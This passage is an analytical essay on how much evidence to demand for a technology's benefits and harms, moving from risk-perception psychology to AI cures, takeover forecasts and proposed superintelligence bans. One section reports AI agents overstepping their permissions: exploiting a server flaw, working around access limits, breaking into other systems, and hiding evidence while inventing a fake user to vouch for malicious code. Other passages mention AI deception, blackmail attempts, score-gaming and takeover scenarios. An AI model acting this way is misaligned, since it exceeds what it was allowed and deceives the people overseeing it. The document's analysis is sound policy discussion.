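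The British scholar David Collingridge identified a problem with waiting for harm to become obvious. Early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to control it well, but by the time they know enough, companies and customers depend on it and resist control. This is another reason to ask for evidence about harm to others before a technology is sold.

But the market doesn't test benefits to other people either. A vaccine might be worth $50 to the person who takes it and $80 to the neighbours he would otherwise infect. At a price of $100 nobody buys it, although its total value is $130. When taxpayers fund a technology for its promised benefits to society, as they did with nanotechnology, no customer checks whether the benefits arrive. The defence therefore supports light regulation of benefits that the buyer can see, and closer scrutiny of everything else, including the benefits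 of drugs. Patients and doctors can pay for useless treatments for years, as the FDA's review of old drugs showed, partly because most people with minor illnesses recover anyway.

### How readily people believe hazards and benefits

Voters and officials bring biases to these questions. In 2014 the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported two American studies in which people rated claims about hazards as more likely to be true than claims about benefits, especially if they saw the world as dangerous. Hazards also outnumbered benefits in the team's collections of urban legends and supernatural beliefs from many cultures.

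A 2017 follow-up used 16 statements, most of them false, and found the tendency stronger among conservatives in two samples of several hundred Americans each. This might have been because a Democrat was president, so the team repeated the study after the 2016 election, and the link with conservatism remained.

With this design, a statement about a hazard may sound more plausible for some unrelated reason. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig avoided that problem in 2009 by wording the same statistic in two ways, as either the share of cases that turned out badly or the share that turned out well. People were more likely to judge the negative version true.

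Fessler attributes the tendency to the unequal consequences of the two errors. Someone who ignores a true warning about a snake may die, while someone who heeds a false one only takes a longer path. This may well be right, but it assumes that heeding a false warning does little harm. A false warning about a vaccine can lead people to refuse it and die of the disease.

### One feeling about risk and benefit

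In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic asked people to rate the risks and benefits of about 40 activities, substances and technologies. People tended to rate the things they thought riskier as less beneficial. In reality, one might expect riskier things to be more beneficial, because people tend to abandon dangerous things that do little good. Alhakami and Slovic linked the pattern in the ratings to each person's overall opinion of the item, which suggests that one general feeling may have shaped both ratings.

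Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this idea in 2000. They expected people in a hurry to rely more on feeling, and found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when they limited the time for each answer. In a second experiment, people read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the risk was low tended to raise their estimate of the benefit, although they had read nothing about benefits. Information about benefits changed judgements of risk in a similar way. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment with more than 1,500 people and found broadly the same pattern.

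Some of these inferences could be reasonable. A reader who learns that an industry has few accidents may conclude that its managers are competent and its products good. But these inferences make public debate worse, because people can think that a critic who proves a risk has also refuted a benefit she never examined, or that a promoter who demonstrates a benefit has also answered a question about safety.

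### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They asked how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 children participants would accept before refusing to vaccinate their own child. Most gave a figure well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance accepted about 5 on average. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 leaves the child with an extra risk of death of 4 in 10,000. People were also more reluctant when the vaccine would kill only children in some vulnerable group and nobody could tell which children belonged to it.

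Ritov and Baron called this preference for harm through inaction "omission bias". Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb challenged the finding in 2003. They asked roughly 300 students and other adults whether they would vaccinate if the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, and a clear majority chose to vaccinate. They argued that the earlier method, which asked people for the maximum risk they would accept, had exaggerated their reluctance. They also argued that people were mainly trying to avoid regret, which led some towards the vaccine and others away from it.

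Evidence from moral judgements is firmer. In 2020 a team including Gilad Feldman repeated a classic experiment with 313 people. Participants judged a tennis player more harshly for recommending a dish that would make his rival ill than for keeping quiet while the rival ordered it. A later review of 21 samples found a moderate average effect that varied widely between studies. So people often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, though this may not be why they avoid vaccines.

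### The same facts and opposite opinions

In a study of more than 1,800 Americans published in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the expectation that the public will agree about a technology once everyone has the facts. About four in five participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some participants gave their opinion of it straight away, and others first read two short, balanced paragraphs about its possible risks and benefits.

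Without the paragraphs, about 61 per cent of people with strongly individualist and hierarchical values thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, as did about the same share of those with strongly communitarian and egalitarian values. Among people who had read the paragraphs, the figures were 86 and 23 per cent. These are estimates from a statistical model for people whose values are some distance from the middle, so most Americans would differ less. In related work in 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found that people who had formed a view of carbon nanotubes interpreted new facts about them in line with that view.

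Kahan's result suggests that the public does not have a general tendency to be too fearful of new technologies. The same text made one group more hopeful and the other more worried.

### Explaining a standard and justifying one

Sunstein uses several psychological findings to explain the appeal of the precautionary principle. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, so air crashes get more attention than heat waves. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010, while the Chernobyl disaster will eventually kill about 4,000. Yet people fear nuclear power intensely and have lived with coal for generations.

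Such explanations don't justify dismissing the other side's standard of proof as a bias, because a person can hold a correct belief for a bad reason. Someone who fears a new pesticide because its name sounds sinister may still be right that it is dangerous, and only evidence about the pesticide can show whether it is. Similarly, the omission studies show that many people think killing is worse than letting die. Many philosophers who have thought carefully about the question agree, and a survey cannot determine whether they are right.

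A tendency isn't justified just because it evolved or because most people share it. A habit of believing warnings may have served our ancestors well on average, but the right threshold for a pesticide still depends on how much damage a false alarm and a missed harm would each do in that case. Democratic governments may have good reasons to respect voters' fears, particularly when voters will bear the risk, but then they should respect their hopes as well.

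The findings are more useful for designing procedures. If people's feelings about a product tend to shape their estimates of both its harms and its benefits, a regulator can assign the two estimates to separate teams and keep each team from seeing the other's figures until both have finished. She can also have both teams read every key statistic in both negative and positive wordings. These steps don't determine how strong the evidence must be, but they make her less likely to apply a stricter standard to one side without noticing.

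## Artificial intelligence: extreme benefits and extreme harms in one argument

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written well-known essays on both the benefits and the dangers of artificial intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He thought it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and so end most infectious disease and most cancer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he described how the same country of geniuses might escape human control, help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or help a government crush its opponents.

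Amodei's case for the benefits starts from the history of biology, where a few discoveries account for much of the progress and the same scientists often make several of them. In the 1980s, biologists knew of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but they took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He infers that talent is scarce and that much more of it could speed up such discoveries tenfold.

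His case for the dangers starts with companies training AI on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In tests, some systems have deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail. He doesn't think disaster is inevitable. He wants laws that make companies disclose what they find, and stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears.

### A premise in common

Both essays assume that systems far more capable than today's are coming. Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could raise living standards enormously. According to Prospect, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects extraordinary health and prosperity alongside machines whose goals are dangerous and unknowable.

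The extreme benefits and the extreme harms both depend on very powerful AI systems arriving, so anyone who doubts that premise should discount both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such systems have a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. If they arrive, they have a 40 per cent chance of ending most disease and a 10 per cent chance of ending human control. The overall chance is then 20 per cent for the benefit and 5 per cent for the harm. A sceptic who puts the chance of arrival at 5 per cent should lower these figures to 2 and 0.5 per cent, but the benefit is still four times as probable as the harm.

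Scepticism about whether dangerous AI systems will ever exist still affects what people should do. If they probably won't, a pause in AI development that deprives people of ordinary products is harder to justify, and so is a trillion-dollar investment that pays off only if those systems are built.

Marc Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction because it came with no testable hypothesis, but in the same essay he wrote that AI could improve everything people care about. One of his examples, a patient tutor for every child, needs little beyond present systems, so he could consistently expect it while doubting extinction. An investor who promises a cure for nearly every disease can't use the same defence. Some critics make the opposite mistake by calling AI companies' promised cures hype and then citing the same companies' forecasts as proof that extinction is near.

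### Where hope and fear need different evidence

Before a good cancer drug designed by an AI system can cure anyone, doctors must test it, regulators must approve it, and factories must make it at a price patients can afford. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share that expectation. But they also criticise people who point to slow clinical trials without asking how to make them faster.

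Obstacles that slow benefits but not harms can justify treating some benefits and harms differently. The maker of a new drug waits years for approval, whereas a terrorist would release a new virus without seeking approval. Other obstacles slow both. An AI system that tried to take over would need electricity, chips and repairs, and at first people would have to supply them.

The fear of losing control assumes that training will give a system goals its developers did not intend, that the system will act on them, and that people will fail to notice or fail to stop it. None of this follows from intelligence alone. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. Hinton compared supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising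 a tough adult. But patients also rely on doctors who know far more than they do, so the comparison is worrying only if there is reason to think the machine's goals would differ from ours.

The fear of misuse applies even to an obedient system. If it can design a cure, it can perhaps also design a poison, so in this case the claim of benefit and the claim of harm are almost the same.

If developers completely lose control of very capable AI systems, the promised cures may never reach anyone. Evidence that developers can control these systems would therefore make the benefits more likely and the harms less likely, so promoters have as much reason as critics to ask for it.

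### What the evidence supported by late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system solved 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials solved 36 per cent.

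Such results make the shared premise much more credible, so they should raise people's estimates of how likely both the benefits and the harms are. They are weaker evidence about the separate premises. A computer can check a proof, but checking a cure takes years of observation, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether a system will stay under control. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

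Evidence of misbehaviour has also accumulated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real systems:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
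- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in those tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

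In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not an accident rate, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and in many of those Claude may have had no reason to break into anything.

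A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, is more worrying. Christiano, whose warning comes below, said a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers objected, the agent hid evidence and invented a second user to vouch for the code.

Anthropic's admission that its own cases happened is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to keep quiet about them. Its judgement that they did little harm suits the company better, so outsiders should check it.

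| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can solve research problems that defeated people for decades | Strong in mathematics, where computers can check the answers |
| AI will cure most diseases | Untested. Better diagnosis and faster drug design would help, but are not cures. |
| AI will make the world economy grow by 10 per cent a year | Has not happened |
| AI agents sometimes break rules or deceive people to finish a task | Several documented cases |
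| AI will pursue lasting goals of its own against human wishes | Unsettled. In the cases above, the agents were trying to finish tasks that people had set. |
| AI could defeat a determined human effort to stop it | Untested |

The extreme claims on both sides are still speculative, but each now has some evidence for its early steps.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In a takeover, as he described it, AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

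He argues that companies reward AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and the systems learn to game the scoring. As the systems become more capable, people find it harder to judge what they do. If AI then takes over AI research, progress may be too fast for anyone to notice problems in time. A company that wanted to slow down at that point might be unable to, because somebody could steal its system and carry on.

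In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was nearer 10 per cent than 1, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. If a takeover so soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply a chance of more than 30 per cent that people would lose control once it existed. Someone could reject either number, but anyone who thinks one in three is far too high should also expect the miracle cures to come later.

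People can check parts of the mechanism Christiano has described. AI systems do game their scoring, and outsiders can test how well a company protects its secrets. The steps about runaway progress and loss of control remain untested, and his percentages are personal judgements.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now", until they can protect their systems and research secrets from theft. This immediate demand is narrower than proof of safety, because companies could meet it without first settling whether superintelligence is safe.

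### Numbers that nobody can check

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urged governments not to base policy on estimates of this kind. They considered three ways to reach a probability. Insurers count past cases, but AI has never caused extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid from a good theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

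They are right that a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. But their objections apply equally to the forecast that AI will fit a century of medical progress into a decade, which also has no past cases or established theory to support it. And a government that refuses to use any number still has to decide whether to permit or restrict the technology.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Bommasani, call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Better protection against engineered viruses, for example, would be useful whether the chance of disaster is 0.1 or 20 per cent. This is good advice for precautions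 with few drawbacks, but it doesn't settle whether to accept one with serious drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development, if it makes sense only when the chance is 20 per cent.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagreed so much about the risks of AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

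The researchers looked for questions that would soon have answers and might bring the groups together. The best one was whether testers would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups disagreed more about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a broader set of terrible outcomes a 40 per cent probability, and the sceptics gave it 30 per cent.

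The study records what 22 people thought before the proofs and incidents of 2026, so it is now mostly useful as history. The sceptics reasonably assumed that the world changes slowly, but anyone who assumes this should also expect cures and economic growth to arrive slowly.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" that officials face because AI may improve faster than scientists can study it. If they act on thin evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to do anything. The report mentions two partial remedies: rules that take effect only when testers find specified warning signs, and requirements for developers to supply evidence of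 safety before release.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in the same year that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from appearing. AI companies have the systems and the data, and they decide what outsiders may study. Tobacco firms, for example, called for more research for decades while obscuring what they knew. Casper and his colleagues therefore want the first laws to produce evidence. They propose 15 measures, such as making developers register their systems, document risks and protect employees who report problems.

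This argument puts the burden of production on developers and leaves open who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. It is strongest for rules with minor drawbacks. It would not justify a ban, because a ban on building a system also prevents people from studying it, though they could still study weaker ones. Developers should also have to produce evidence for the benefits they claim. For example, a company that asks for lighter rules because its AI will save lives could be made to register its medical trials in advance and report the failures.

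According to AGORA's summary (2025), the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an American bill, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to establish a programme for testing advanced AI systems, which would include classified tests.

### What the proposed bans would require

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* whose signatories included Hinton and Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The best argument for the ban is that people would keep most of what AI offers. Companies could still build systems for finding drugs or teaching children, and would have to give up only those that might escape control.

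People would give up little under the prohibition if narrower systems could deliver the cures. If only superintelligence could deliver them, the prohibition would postpone all the benefits described in Amodei's first essay, and its supporters should count the people who would die in the meantime.

The standard of proof is also very high. In the 2023 study, eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the forecasters' views, so a broad consensus might take decades even if the evidence were good. Supporters can reply that a mistake would be permanent and affect everyone. But it would help to say which test results should persuade the remaining doubters. No experiment can meet the condition of public support, because that condition concerns people's right to refuse a risk.

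Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go further in some ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It has not become law.

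Its sponsors can fairly argue from the companies' own statements and behaviour. When a developer says publicly that its product might end humanity, critics can use that statement as part of their evidence. Sanders's Senate office complains that the companies have not backed up their words with meaningful steps and are racing to build more advanced systems without proper precautions.

The pause and the ban assign the burden differently. The pause ends once officials set up an agency and its rules, which any government could do. The summary of the ban mentions no evidence that would lift it. The ban also covers any system with broad human-level ability, dangerous or not, and the largest promised benefits require such a system. A ban that depended on failed safety tests would target the harm more directly, though supporters of the broader ban might answer that nobody yet has reliable tests.

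An earlier proposal from Sanders would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law that, among other things, required the government to approve AI products as "safe and effective" before release (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). This is the standard for drugs, but a drug company names the disease it wants to treat. Regulators could decide whether an AI system reads X-rays well, but it's hard to see what "effective" would mean for a system that people use for everything from poetry to tax returns.

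### Growth against extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g but has a chance δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). He chooses T to make

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u(c) is the wellbeing of a person who consumes c, and death counts as zero. If it is worth starting at all, people should stop when

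v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them.

Suppose g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, though Jones admits the 1 per cent is made up. People should then continue until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and v reaches 10 only when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three.

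If γ is 2 and present consumption counts as 1, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57 per cent. People should stop at that point, after four and a half years, having run a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so they should not start, whichever value of γ is right.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, and AI may also make people live longer. With γ at 2, a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so it is 6 today and always stays below 7. Each year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before, half because of deaths and half because of other discounting. A wellbeing of 7 in every year would therefore be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discounted shortfall from 7 adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25,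 so people's future is worth 350 − 25, or 325.

If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, their future would be worth 350. The gamble is worthwhile only if

(1 − risk) × 350 > 325,

which means a risk below about 7 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, the future would be worth 7/0.015, or about 467, and people should accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

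| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, the model supports a strong asymmetry between extinction and wealth, but a much weaker one between extinction and longer lives. Poor people should also accept more risk for growth than rich people should, because extra consumption benefits them more.

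Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7 to 3 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, partly because the birth rate stays the same and the population grows faster from then on. Jones shows that the result does not depend entirely on that growth, because even if the same number of people were born each year, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent for someone who simply adds up wellbeing.

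These limits apply only if the benefits are certain once humanity survives. Suppose instead that AI would certainly bring infinite wealth but had only a one in five chance of halving the death rate. With γ at 2, the future would be worth 0.2 × 467 + 0.8 × 350, or about 373, and the acceptable risk would fall from 30 to 13 per cent. A promoter who cites the 30 per cent figure therefore has to show that AI is very likely to halve the death rate.

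Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people disagree. The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) added both in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Small changes to such models can easily reverse their results. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice under some assumptions where it had not been before.

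### Surgery or roulette

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to join them. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when

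(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models a third option, waiting while researchers make the technology safer. To simplify his reasoning, suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. He assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch, so a year's delay loses 2.5 per cent of the benefit. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent. That is a 10 per cent gain, so waiting is clearly better. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. After nine years the risk is about 19 per cent, and waiting another year would lose more than it gained. If research removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, people should launch at once, because the first year's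 delay would gain 1 per cent and lose 2.5 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the death rate, which is about 0.75 per cent a year. Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the best delay in the example is 19 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is about 7 per cent. The true answer would be in between, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

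In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is often to move quickly until superintelligence exists and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers would learn most about safety once they could study the real system. Christiano fears such a pause would fail because somebody would steal the system, so he wants to pause now. Much of their disagreement about timing therefore depends on whether companies can keep a finished superintelligence secure, which outsiders could partly test.

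Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects, or computing power might build up and cause a more dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them. Someone who wants Christiano to justify his 10 per cent should ask the same of anyone who says a pause would probably make things worse.

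Bostrom's calculations count only people who already exist. In a note on the forum version of the paper, he says that other factors would matter in deciding the best timing overall. In "Astronomical Waste" he had counted future people and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, so not everyone with a personal stake in longer life accepts that case.

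### Arguing about priors

Some people who debate an AI pause would rather stop talking about burdens of proof. They complain that saying "the burden is on you" ends the conversation, because it suggests that one side doesn't have to justify its position. They want each person to state a prior, which is the probability they assign before considering the particular evidence, and explain where it comes from.

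One person might estimate the risk from AI by starting from new technologies in general, very few of which have threatened humanity. Another might start from cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one, which often ended badly for the weaker group. A third might start from surveys of experts. The first person's prior for catastrophe might be 1 in 1,000 and the second's 1 in 5. If they then see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, the first person's estimate rises to about 1 per cent and the second's to about 71 per cent. They can see that they mostly disagree about which past cases resemble AI, and argue about that.

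Stating priors also makes double standards easier to spot. Someone who assigns a low prior to an AI disaster because so few new technologies have caused disasters should also assign a low prior to AI curing nearly every disease, because no technology has done that.

Priors do not settle everything, though. A person can announce a high prior, and nobody can show that it is wrong when there are few similar cases. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause, because one of them minds extinction more or expects to die soon without a cure. A legislature must also decide what happens to a company whose safety tests are inconclusive. If the law does not cover this case, the company may launch, which puts the burden of proof on its critics even though nobody has argued that it belongs there.
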